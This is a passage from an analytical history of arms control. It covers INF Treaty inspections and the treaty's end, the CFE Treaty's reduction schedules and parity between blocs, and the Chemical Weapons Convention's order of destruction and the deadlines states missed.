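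The last major element was permanent monitoring at one factory gate in each country. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II rocket motors. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how they checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans chose Votkinsk, a town closed to foreigners, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile. Because one stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside, American inspectors could weigh and measure each missile canister that left the plant, image its contents, and have up to eight canisters a year opened.

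Each side could also return to declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a total of 185 visits over 13 years. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 American inspections of all kinds in that period and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, American planners initially expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

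*To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, called the inspections oversold. This was partly right, because inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites, and a government with secret missiles was unlikely to keep them at a declared one. The inspections were better at establishing what was at declared sites and making those sites useless for cheating. Elsewhere, each side still depended on satellites and other intelligence.

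### Why a ban was easier to check

The ceiling of 100 warheads agreed at Reykjavik would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia. If an American satellite had photographed an SS-20 on a Siberian road, the missile might have been one of the legal 33. To prove a violation, the United States would have had to show that 34 different missiles existed at the same time, whereas under a complete ban it would have had to show only one.

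Suppose that the Soviet Union had ten secret missiles and that each had a 5 per cent chance of being spotted on any given day. Under a ban, the chance of spotting at least one would be about 40 per cent a day. If 33 legal missiles were also moving around, proving a violation by counting would require seeing at least 34 of the 43 on the same day, and the chance of that would be practically zero. Numbered tags on the legal missiles would narrow the difference, because any missile without a tag would be illegal. But satellites cannot read the tags, so someone would have to get close enough to do so.

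A residual force also gives a cheater a legal reason to keep factories, spare parts and trained crews, and to conduct test flights. Under a ban, all of these are suspicious, and a hidden force gradually becomes less reliable without them. A ban has less of this advantage if similar weapons remain legal. The INF Treaty banned cruise missiles on land but permitted them on ships and aircraft. It even allowed a country to test a naval cruise missile from land, as long as it used a fixed launcher intended only for tests. According to the United States, Russia later used this exception.

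### The end of the ban

Inspections under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban itself had no end date. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the American account, given in 2018 by Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence. In his account, Russia had begun developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for naval missiles, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither flight looked illegal by itself, but Russia used them together to develop a mobile land-based missile of forbidden range.

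Russia denied that the 9M729 missile could fly that far and said that its longest test had covered less than 480 kilometres. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the Romanian launchers were harmless. Washington insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Displaying the missile would not have shown how far it could fly, but the United States never published its data on the missile's flights. The American account was still more convincing, because it explained how the tests fitted together and NATO governments accepted it.

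President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it gave formal notice on 2 February 2019. Both countries suspended their obligations that day, and the treaty ended six months later. China was also part of the reason, because it had never joined and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, had said in 2017 that the Russian violation would not bring a significant military advantage, but by October 2018 he was calling the situation untenable. He apparently objected less to the missile itself than to being bound by a treaty that Russia was breaking.

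The failure does not count against the elimination schedule, which both sides had completed 28 years earlier. Inspectors could confirm that each item on a known list was gone, but after 2001 they were no longer there to look for new missiles that violated the ban. Longer inspections might not have caught the 9M729, a cruise missile, because the treaty provided for monitoring only at factories that assembled ballistic missiles, and short-notice visits did not include missile production plants. Destroying the old missiles did at least make a return slow. By the American account, Russia needed roughly a decade to get from secret development to its first deployment, reportedly in December 2016.

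Both countries have since returned to weapons of this range. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania, which made the Russian complaint seem more plausible. In April 2024 it took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. According to Ukraine, the launch came from Kapustin Yar, where Soviet crews had destroyed the last SS-20s. In August 2025 Russia dropped its self-imposed moratorium on deploying such missiles, and in December Belarus announced that the Oreshnik had arrived on its territory.

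## The CFE Treaty and the reduction of two blocs to parity

The missile treaties did not limit the armies facing each other in central Europe. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks about those armies in 1973 but reached no agreement for more than fifteen years. They then negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in twenty months, and 22 states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Its rule for making the stronger side cut more was simpler than those in START I and the INF Treaty.

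### Fifteen years without a baseline

The earlier talks, on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. Seven years later, delegates from twelve NATO and seven Warsaw Pact countries were still meeting every week (Brady, *Negotiating European Security*, 1981).

FAS's *CFE Chronology* sets out the opening positions. NATO wanted the United States to withdraw 29,000 soldiers from Central Europe and the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank army of 68,000. Both alliances would then come down to a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact wanted each alliance to remove 20,000 troops first, and then every country to make a 15 per cent cut. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, the common ceiling would have required NATO to cut 90,000 to 100,000 troops and the Pact about 240,000, on Western figures.

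The Pact's plan would also have limited each country separately, including West Germany. Bluth uses newly available archives to examine how the Eastern side tried to keep its advantages while constraining West German forces.

In June 1976 the Pact declared that it had 815,000 ground troops in the area. NATO estimated 956,000, and the two sides never resolved the difference. To reach 700,000, the Pact would have had to withdraw 115,000 soldiers by its own count and 256,000 by NATO's. If it had withdrawn 115,000 and NATO's estimate was right, 841,000 would have remained. The Pact would have announced that it had finished, and NATO would have accused it of cheating. Percentage cuts had the same problem, since 15 per cent of the declared force was less than 13 per cent of NATO's estimate.

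The same figures determined which method was fair. NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* reported that in December 1976 NATO claimed the Pact had over 150,000 more ground troops, which implies that NATO had roughly 800,000. If the Pact had 815,000, the two sides were already about equal, and a percentage cut and a common ceiling would have had nearly the same result. If it had 956,000, equal percentage cuts would have preserved its lead of almost a fifth. The Pact could hardly accept NATO's count without conceding most of NATO's case for a ceiling.

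Both sides tried to avoid the dispute with withdrawals of fixed numbers of troops, which required no agreed total. In 1979 NATO proposed withdrawing 30,000 Soviet and 13,000 American soldiers as a first step. By December 1985 it had reduced these numbers to 11,500 and 5,000, with 30 inspections a year, and was willing to postpone agreement on the totals. But, as in the 1961 dispute, watching soldiers leave would not have shown how many remained, and any later ceiling would still have required a baseline.

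### Gorbachev accepts unequal cuts

In April 1986 Gorbachev proposed large cuts in the forces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, with on-site inspection if necessary. According to FAS, he also conceded that NATO might reasonably see the larger Soviet forces as a threat, and that the side with more forces should cut more. In September the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Stockholm that let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its territory, a year before the INF Treaty opened Soviet missile bases to inspection. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks whatever NATO did.

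When the new talks opened on 9 March 1989, NATO proposed a limit of 20,000 tanks for each alliance. The Pact proposed the same number on 23 May. In eleven weeks the two sides had settled whether to cut by percentages or to set ceilings, a dispute that had blocked the Vienna talks since 1973. Soviet generals may have found equal numbers easier to accept because, as Bluth notes, they thought the conventional balance was shifting towards the West anyway.

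The negotiators also counted mainly equipment rather than soldiers. A tank is much easier to find and count than a soldier, and it still exists after its unit disbands. The negotiators had planned to limit American and Soviet troops as well, but dropped this in September 1990, after German unification and Soviet withdrawals had made the limits obsolete.

### A share of the excess

The treaty gave each alliance the same ceiling in five categories of equipment and limited any one state to about a third of the two alliances' combined ceiling. The table shows these limits beside the cuts the Congressional Budget Office calculated in a memorandum printed with *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*. The NATO figures exclude the weapons Germany had just inherited from East Germany.

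| | Ceiling for each alliance | Limit for one state | Warsaw Pact must cut | NATO must cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,191 | 3,615 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 12,949 | 0 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 6,953 | 118 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 1,572 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The treaty also set limits for zones within Europe, so that an alliance could not comply with the totals and still mass its tanks at the border. In the innermost zone, which included Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, each side could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. On the northern and southern flanks, from Norway to the Caucasus, it could have 4,700. In the treaty text reproduced by FAS, the article on the flanks begins with a promise that the "security of each State Party is not affected adversely at any stage". This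 is very close to the test in McCloy's draft of June 1961, and it proved to have the same weakness, because Russia later complained that the flank limits made it less secure.

Article VIII sets the schedule (FCDO 1993). Each state had a "reduction liability" in every category, equal to at least the difference between its holdings and the maximum it had declared for itself. It had to eliminate 25 per cent of that excess within 16 months of the treaty's entry into force, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of it within 40.

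Applied to the tanks of the two alliances, the rule gives these figures:

| Deadline | Share of excess removed | Pact has removed | NATO has removed | Pact has left | NATO has left | Pact's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33,191 | 22,757 | 10,434 |
| 16 months | 25% | 3,298 | 904 | 29,893 | 21,853 | 8,040 |
| 28 months | 60% | 7,915 | 2,169 | 25,276 | 20,588 | 4,688 |
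| 40 months | 100% | 13,191 | 3,615 | 20,000 | 19,142 | 858 |

Both sides remove the same percentage of their excess in each phase, but the Pact removes about 3.65 tanks for every one NATO removes because its excess is 3.65 times as large. A side that starts with *h* tanks and has a ceiling of *c* has *h* − *s*(*h* − *c*) left after removing a share *s* of its excess. If both sides have the same ceiling, the gap between them shrinks to (1 − *s*) times its starting size. Here the gap ends at 858 tanks instead of zero because NATO's members had allotted themselves 858 fewer tanks than the treaty allowed.

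The CFE negotiators could use three percentages to cover 22 states and five categories, or up to 110 separate schedules, whereas START I set separate ceilings for each phase. Nobody had to bargain over how much faster the Soviet Union should cut than Belgium.

The risk of going first was also small. If the Pact had made its whole first cut at once while NATO waited, it would still have had 29,893 tanks to NATO's 22,757. It could have fallen behind only in the last phase, and by at most 588 tanks. NATO, as the weaker side, had more reason to worry, but making its first cut of 904 tanks early would have widened the Pact's lead by less than a tenth.

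The treaty set no intermediate ceilings. According to FAS's *Article VI*, states did not have to be within their maximum levels until month 40. A state could therefore bring in new tanks while it scrapped old ones, but each addition to its declared holdings increased its reduction liability.

In the first 120 days each state could eliminate equipment at no more than two sites, so most of what it had declared was still there when inspectors came to check the baseline. After that it could use up to 20 sites at once, and it could not refuse inspection of any of them. According to FAS, crews eliminating an aircraft had to cut off its nose and tail or crush its fuselage by at least 30 per cent. States could also turn tanks into civilian vehicles, put them on display or use them for target practice.

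### Moving equipment before the count

The treaty calculated each state's required reductions from its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater. Moving tanks out of Europe after signing would therefore not have lowered a state's required reductions, but moving them before signing did. Equipment east of the Urals did not count.

Soviet figures reproduced by FAS show 41,580 tanks west of the Urals in July 1988 and 20,694 on the day before the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had declared the earlier number, the Pact would have had to eliminate about 34,000 tanks instead of 13,191. Gorbachev's announced cuts probably explain part of the fall, but the Soviet Union had also moved 57,300 tanks, guns and other equipment limited by the treaty beyond the Urals, according to the FAS chronology.

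American intelligence had lost track of these transfers. When Soviet officials handed over their baseline figures, some NATO officials suspected them of leaving out as many as 40,000 weapons. By early 1991 the Americans had lowered their estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000. The Soviet figures were therefore fairly accurate, and the transfers did not violate the treaty.

The transfers were also less dangerous than they looked, because the equipment would have to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's eastern border, according to the Congressional Budget Office. But a country can bring back a stored tank much more easily than it can replace a destroyed one. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the transferred items by the end of 1995, and to leave the evidence where satellites could see it. This was only about a quarter of what it had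 moved, and the promise was politically binding but not part of the treaty.

Russia missed the deadline and in May 1996 promised to finish by 2000. The other states agreed to count equipment that had rusted in the open air as destroyed, provided inspectors could look at representative examples.

### Three divisions join the navy

The second manoeuvre caused more trouble, although it involved far less equipment. The treaty did not cover naval forces, and the Soviet Union declared that three of its motorised rifle divisions now belonged to the navy. This would have exempted their equipment and that of the marines and coastal defence forces, a total of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces.

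No other signatory accepted this. If a government could exempt one division from the treaty by transferring it to naval command, it could exempt others the same way. In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". President Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union gave way.

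They reached a compromise in June 1991. The units stayed in the navy and kept their equipment, but it counted against the Soviet ceilings, and the Soviet Union promised to eliminate an equal amount elsewhere. It could take half of the tanks and artillery from stocks east of the Urals, and could modify 753 of the armoured vehicles into a type that the treaty did not limit. Inspectors could visit the naval units only by challenge inspection. FAS's *Inspections and Verification* explains that a state may refuse such an inspection if it offers other assurance that no limited equipment is there. The Soviet Union thus gained some secrecy but not a larger force. This worked better than the settlement over the Urals because the offset was legally binding and the equipment again counted against the ceilings.

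### What the reductions achieved

The reduction period ran from July 1992 to November 1995. FAS gives these holdings for all five categories together:

| | July 1992 | November 1995 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet states | 71,080 | 39,581 | 44% |
| of which Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | 41% |
| Germany | 22,300 | 8,599 | 61% |
| United States, in Europe | 12,846 | 4,718 | 63% |

By May 1996 the members had eliminated more than 58,000 items and carried out over 2,500 inspections. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had not quite finished their reductions when the 40-month period ended.

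The treaty was not the only cause of these reductions. It allowed the United States to keep 4,006 tanks in Europe, but by 1995 the United States had 1,254 there. It had sent forces to the Gulf War and was shrinking its army after the Cold War. Germany had no use for most of the East German equipment, and Russia could not afford its share of the Soviet army. All three would probably have cut a great deal even without a treaty. The treaty had more effect on how they made the cuts, because it required states to eliminate excess equipment under inspection rather than store it somewhere in Europe.

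### Parity between blocs when one has gone

The negotiators had defined parity between two "groups of States Parties", a phrase that French diplomats suggested to avoid naming the alliances. The Warsaw Pact dissolved its military structure in the spring of 1991, before the treaty entered into force. The Eastern European governments still acted as a group under the treaty because they did not want to lose it.

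The same ceilings would now leave the Soviet Union weaker than NATO. The Congressional Budget Office compared the ground forces that each side could bring to Central Europe, adjusted for the quality of their weapons. In 1988 the Pact had been about 1.5 times as strong as NATO. With its allies gone and the treaty carried out, the Soviet Union would be about 0.6 times as strong as NATO.

Then the Soviet Union broke up too, and its successor states divided its quotas in Tashkent in May 1992. Russia received 6,400 tanks and Ukraine 4,080, according to Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*. The reduction rule was easy to keep, because each new state could subtract its quota from its holdings and apply the same three percentages. But Russia's tank quota was only about a third of NATO's ceiling.

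The overall quota did not constrain Russia much, as Russia had only 5,492 tanks in the area by November 1995. Russia objected to the limits on where it could put them, including those on the flank zone, which covered its Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts. In March 1993 Defence Minister Pavel Grachev argued that the strategic situation had changed and that Russia should be able to move weapons between districts within the same total. That September Russia proposed suspending the flank limits altogether.

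NATO members had reason to resist, since the flank limits protected Norway and Turkey. Russia's complaint was also reasonable, because the limits had been designed for a Soviet Union whose western front was in Germany, and Russia's unstable border was now in the Caucasus. In May 1996 the parties removed several Russian regions from the flank zone and applied the old limits to the rest. In the original, larger zone, Russia could have up to 1,897 tanks until May 1999 and 1,800 after that.

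This still left the two groups in place while former Warsaw Pact members were joining NATO. In Istanbul in November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with separate ceilings for each state and each territory. NATO had opposed national limits in 1973, when they would have applied to West Germany.

The adapted treaty never entered into force because the two sides could not agree on who should move first. Russia had promised in Istanbul to withdraw its troops from Moldova and reduce its forces in Georgia, and NATO members would not ratify until it did. According to NTI, Russia called this condition illegitimate because it considered the troops a matter between itself and the two countries. Russia had ratified the treaty and declared in 2002 that it met the new weapons limits, so the number of tanks was no longer the main obstacle. NATO could fairly say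 that Russia was breaking a promise and keeping troops where the host did not want them. But NATO's condition also left Russia bound by the original treaty, which still counted Poland in the Eastern group, and gave Moscow a good excuse to stop complying.

Russia announced in July 2007 that it would suspend the treaty, and in December it stopped supplying data and admitting inspectors. Among other things, it wanted lower ceilings for NATO to compensate for the alliance's new members. NATO states kept meeting their treaty obligations to Russia until November 2011, when they stopped meeting some of them, such as the exchange of data. In March 2015 Russia also left the group that handled disputes.

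Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, 21 months after it invaded Ukraine. It blamed events in Ukraine and NATO's recent enlargement, according to TRT World's *NATO formally suspends Cold War-era security treaty after Russia pullout*. The same day, NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary", since they could not keep observing limits that Russia ignored. The American suspension took effect on 7 December. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) cited a fundamental change of circumstances as the justification.

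*The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) suggests that the treaty's definitions, equipment categories and inspection procedures could still be useful in a ceasefire in Ukraine. In September 2026, however, President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended the 1996 flank agreement, which had limited Ukraine to 400 tanks in the Odesa region.

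## The order of destruction in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CFE Treaty divided its cuts between two alliances, but a ban on chemical weapons had to work for dozens of separate states. Most had no stocks, a few had perhaps a thousand tonnes, and two had tens of thousands. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let states go on making and storing them. In the 1980s the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva worked on a convention to abolish them. Delegates agreed that every state would destroy its stock within ten years of the convention's entry into force and that none should gain a military advantage along the way, but they could not agree on how much each state should destroy and when.

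### The fear of being disarmed first

Under the simplest draft rule, each state would destroy at least one-ninth of its stock in each of nine yearly periods, starting a year after entry into force. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains why this worried states with small stocks. Suppose one state has 40,000 tonnes and another has 1,000, and that a stock of less than 1,000 tonnes is of little use in a war. The small state drops below that level with its first cut. The large state still has 4,444 tonnes after eight of its nine cuts, so for about eight years only it would have a usable stock.

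France raised this objection most persistently. Its ambassador, Pierre Morel, warned against a treaty for "the disarmament of disarmed countries" in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Thirteenth Plenary Meeting* (1987). States would declare their stocks only 30 days after the convention took effect, so a government would have to join before it knew what its neighbours had. If a technical problem or political crisis then stalled destruction, one or two states would still have chemical weapons and the rest would not.

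Morel proposed that any state could keep a "security stock" until the end of the eighth year and destroy it in the last two. Every security stock would be the same size, somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 tonnes, and would consist only of munitions filled with one family of nerve agents. A state could also run one factory, under international control, to replace defective munitions. It could spread the stock over as many as five sites and record their locations in a sealed envelope, which inspectors would open only if another state demanded an inspection. Morel feared that publishing the locations would invite a pre-emptive attack.

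Pakistan's ambassador spoke next and said he was dismayed, because secret stockpiles would defeat the main purpose of the ban. Other delegations complained that the plan would legalize a build-up. They had a strong case, since a state that had never owned chemical weapons could have acquired 2,000 tonnes under a treaty to abolish them. Twenty such states would have added 40,000 tonnes, about as much as the Soviet Union had. Morel replied that these states could arm themselves anyway by staying out of the convention, and that inside it they would at least face inspections. This made some sense for a state that already had chemical weapons, but very little for one that did not. France later withdrew the proposal.

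### Making the largest holders go first

Morel had mentioned two other solutions and rejected both because they would delay the ban. One was for the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their stocks under a separate agreement before other states had to cut theirs. The other was to reserve the first five years of the convention for reductions by those two countries. West Germany and Italy formally proposed the second. Under their plan, the owners of the largest stocks would cut them to an agreed level in five yearly steps. After a review conference, which could not change the timetable, all states would eliminate their remaining stocks at an even pace.

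Delegates called this kind of convergence "levelling out". Bernauer explains that it would leave all possessors with roughly equal stocks at some point before the end. One draft included a table for the maximum stock each state could still have at the end of each year, which would have required larger holders to destroy more, but nobody filled it in. The Soviet Union accepted levelling out in 1987, but only by the ninth year, which France considered too late.

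In March 1988, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1988), Morel added that levelling out did not address the case of a country that joined the convention only in the eighth year, after the others had destroyed nearly everything. He also said France could not accept a "virtual chemical monopoly" for one country in Europe, clearly meaning the Soviet Union.

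Negotiators also had to compare stocks in order to level them out, but a tonne of one agent can be much deadlier than a tonne of another. China suggested multiplying weight by toxicity. Belgium wanted to convert every lethal agent into an equivalent weight of mustard gas. Mongolia thought such formulas too complicated and proposed weighing the chemicals within a few broad categories, which is close to what the convention did.

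The United States proposed to deal with latecomers by keeping a reserve. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stock within eight years of the convention's entry into force if the Soviet Union joined. The United States would destroy the last 2 per cent only when every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The reserve would have been 600 tonnes out of 30,000, less than the smallest security stock France had suggested. But a single holdout could have kept the United States from finishing, and it was unclear which states counted as capable. States without chemical weapons would have had to give up the option permanently while the United States kept some weapons for as long as it saw a threat.

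Bush dropped the condition in May 1991 and promised to destroy all U.S. chemical weapons within ten years. He also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the convention was in force. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the ban covers retaliation, so nobody could lawfully have used a security stock even after a chemical attack.

### The 1990 agreement

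On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed the kind of separate agreement that Morel had thought unlikely. Both countries would stop producing chemical weapons and, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, destroy their stocks down to an equal ceiling of 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. If the Soviet Union had 40,000 tonnes and the United States 30,000, they would have had to destroy 35,000 and 25,000 tonnes respectively. Inspectors from each country would watch the other's work.

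A ceiling of 5,000 tonnes would still have left the United States and the Soviet Union each with five times as much as a state with 1,000 tonnes, but it would have removed most of the disparity early in the multilateral schedule. The agreement never entered into force, and the Soviet Union could not have carried it out quickly. In November 1990 a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had no means of destroying chemical weapons safely on a large scale (Hansard (1990)).

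According to The Trench (2018), the bargain had the side effect of weakening the push for a global ban, because it eased the worst fears about the two largest arsenals. The Gulf War of 1991, against an Iraq that had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, revived that push.

### Why the adopted schedule starts slowly

The drafts kept the equal yearly cuts until 1992. That February the Russian foreign minister told the Conference that Russia would have serious problems meeting the ten-year deadline and might find it very hard to ratify the convention. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the committee's chairman writes that he sent the Russian authorities a list of questions and had no answers by the time he presented his draft in June. Negotiators kept the ten-year deadline but let destruction start later and more slowly, then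 speed up towards the end. The chairman admitted that they had chosen the new percentages with too little detailed knowledge of Russia's difficulties.

States signed the convention in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The schedule is in Part IV(A) of its verification annex, the text of which is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Paragraph 16 sorts weapons into three categories:

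- Category 1 consists of weapons based on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous ones, such as nerve agents and mustard gas.
- Category 2 consists of weapons based on any other chemical.
- Category 3 consists of empty munitions and of equipment made specially for using chemical weapons.

States had to start destroying their Category 2 and 3 weapons within a year and finish within five, in equal yearly amounts. They had to destroy at least 1 per cent of their Category 1 weapons by the end of year three, 20 per cent by year five, 45 per cent by year seven and all of them by year ten.

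The table compares the most that a large holder (40,000 tonnes) and a small one (1,000 tonnes) could still have under three of the schedules. For the West German and Italian plan, it assumes equal yearly steps and an agreed level of 1,000 tonnes.

| Tonnes left at the end of | One-ninth a year: large | One-ninth a year: small | German–Italian plan: large | German–Italian plan: small | Adopted text: large | Adopted text: small |
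|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 31,111 | 778 | 16,600 | 1,000 | 39,600 | 990 |
| Year 5 | 22,222 | 556 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 800 |
| Year 7 | 13,333 | 333 | 600 | 600 | 22,000 | 550 |
| Year 9 | 4,444 | 111 | 200 | 200 | 22,000 | 550 |
| Year 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What levelling out still meant

Paragraph 15 bases the order of destruction on "the principle of levelling out", but the deadlines require proportional cuts, which do not level out the stocks before the end. A 45 per cent cut reduces a stock of 40,000 tonnes to 22,000 and one of 1,000 tonnes to 550, so the larger is still forty times the smaller. The Soviet Union had wanted proportional cuts for troops in 1955, and the United States had wanted them for missiles in 1962.

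The negotiating record suggests that the term "levelling out" had lost most of its meaning before 1992. By 1989 delegates were also using it for the rule that states destroy one-ninth of their stocks a year, under which stocks become similar only when they are nearly gone. The slower schedule removed even that late convergence, since a state may keep 55 per cent of its Category 1 weapons until the last day of year ten. The chairman's note attributes the new pace to Russia's difficulties and does not redefine levelling out. The phrase was probably left over from drafts with different numbers. It now meant only that all states had to reach the same percentages, and finally zero, by the same dates.

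The CFE rule, under which each state removed a fixed share of its excess, would have given the same result, because when the ceiling is zero, a state's whole stock is excess. To make large and small stockpiles closer in size earlier, the convention would have needed intermediate ceilings like those in START I, but set in tonnes.

The slow start benefited small holders somewhat. A state with 1,000 tonnes could keep 550 until year ten, whereas the rule of one-ninth a year would have left it with 333 after year seven. But the state with 40,000 tonnes could keep 22,000, which did not help the states that feared it.

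The rules on storage probably protected small states better than the percentages did. A state had to declare the exact location of each depot, let inspectors count what was there, and stop moving weapons out except to destroy them. The remaining weapons got older, because the state could maintain them but could not replace the chemical agent or the munition bodies. France had wanted to use its special factory to make such replacements. The state also had to get rid of its empty shells and bombs by the end of year five, which would have made agent stored in bulk tanks hard to use.

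The percentages for Category 1 are also not weighted by toxicity, despite the formulas delegates had proposed, so a state could begin with its least useful agents. Russia had some 6,000 tonnes of lewisite, an arsenic-based blistering agent, at Kambarka in the Udmurt republic, according to Hadlington. Destroying it would have eliminated 15 per cent of Russia's 40,000 tonnes, three-quarters of the 20 per cent due by year five, without destroying any nerve agent.

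### Counting weapons that are not yet mixed

A binary weapon holds two less poisonous chemicals apart and combines them into the final agent only on the way to the target. A state could try to exploit this by destroying the ingredient that is easy to replace and keeping the one that is hard to replace. Paragraph 18 prevents this by counting a binary weapon as the tonnage of finished agent that its key component could produce if none of it went to waste.

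Suppose, with invented figures, a state declares 100 tonnes of a key component, enough to make 130 tonnes of agent, so its stock counts as 130 tonnes. If its weapons contain 0.8 tonnes of the other component for each tonne of the key one, it needs 80 tonnes of the other component. If it has declared 95 tonnes, it must destroy the surplus 15 over the first two years of operations. After that, whenever it destroys 10 tonnes of the key component, it must also destroy 8 tonnes of the other, and at the end of each year it may keep only enough of the other component to match the key component it has left.

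### Extensions

The chairman wanted to make an extension "unlikely but not entirely impossible". States worried about the remaining weapons would not have accepted a simple move to a 15-year deadline or a routine procedure for getting an extension.

A state that expected to miss an intermediate deadline had to apply for an extension at least 180 days in advance and explain how it would meet the next one. If it got more time for the 20 per cent, it still had to destroy the full 45 per cent two years later, unless it applied again. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, made a recommendation on each request, and the conference of all members decided.

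A state that needed more time to meet the final deadline had to apply by the end of year nine. The conference could extend the deadline only as far as necessary, and no later than 29 April 2012, 15 years after entry into force. During the extension, the state had to report every 90 days, and the Council could set conditions, such as extra inspections. The convention has no procedure for a state that has not finished destroying its weapons after 15 years.

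### Missed deadlines

Members declared more than 71,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it held by Russia and the United States. By April 2007, the ten-year deadline for destroying the whole stock, six states had destroyed almost 32 per cent of it, according to the Center for Strategic Decision Research. Poitevin (2007) notes that every declared possessor except Albania had asked for and received an extension. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, finished about ten weeks late without one.

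Russia missed its first deadline, which was to destroy 1 per cent of its stockpile by April 2000. It had no working destruction plant until December 2002 and reached 1 per cent in 2003. The Soviet government had built a plant at Chapayevsk in the 1980s but abandoned it after local protests, and in the 1990s Russia had little money for new ones. It relied partly on foreign aid, and the US Congress held up the American share for a time.

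The United States had the money and technology to destroy its weapons, and had started before the convention took effect. Its delays came mainly from disputes over safety. People living near the depots objected to incinerators, and Congress barred the army from moving the weapons to existing incinerators in other states. Congress told the army to look for other methods for the depots in Colorado and Kentucky, and the plants there began work only in 2015 and 2019. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also attributes American and Russian requests for more time to technical complications and environmental concerns. By its figures, the United States had destroyed nearly 90 per cent of its stock and Russia 57 per cent around the time of the final deadline.

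States could foresee the breach. In early 2008 an American official, Donald Mahley, suggested a working group to consider what to do if states missed the 2012 limit. The Arms Control Association's *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2008) predicted that countries wanting to draw attention to possible American and Russian non-compliance would oppose this. In late 2011 the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue under closer supervision. They could not extend the deadline again without amending the convention, so they required each late state to name a planned completion date, finish as soon as possible and report regularly. The Executive Council also sent delegations to the plants every year, which IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention* describes as a way to show how seriously members took the matter.

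Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in September 2017, more than five years after the deadline, and the United States finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after it. Iran had a fair point that two great powers had broken a central obligation and faced almost no consequences. A small state that missed the deadline by as much might have been treated more harshly.

Still, being late gave neither country much of an advantage. Both were late, both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and inspectors could see that the remaining stocks were shrinking and that nobody was renewing them. The delays also had visible, ordinary causes: unbuilt plants, court cases and a lack of money. A government that planned to keep its chemical weapons would hardly have spent billions of dollars destroying most of them. Other members therefore had little reason to rearm or leave.

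Even the situation that France had feared in 1987 came about without much harm. India, which had declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard gas, destroyed the last of it in 2009, when Russia still had more than half of its 40,000 tonnes. India did not complain of being exposed, presumably because it had never meant its stock to deter Russia or the United States. Its main rivals, Pakistan and China, had declared no stocks. The fear of unequal stocks had come from the Cold War in Europe, which ended before any country had to follow the schedule.

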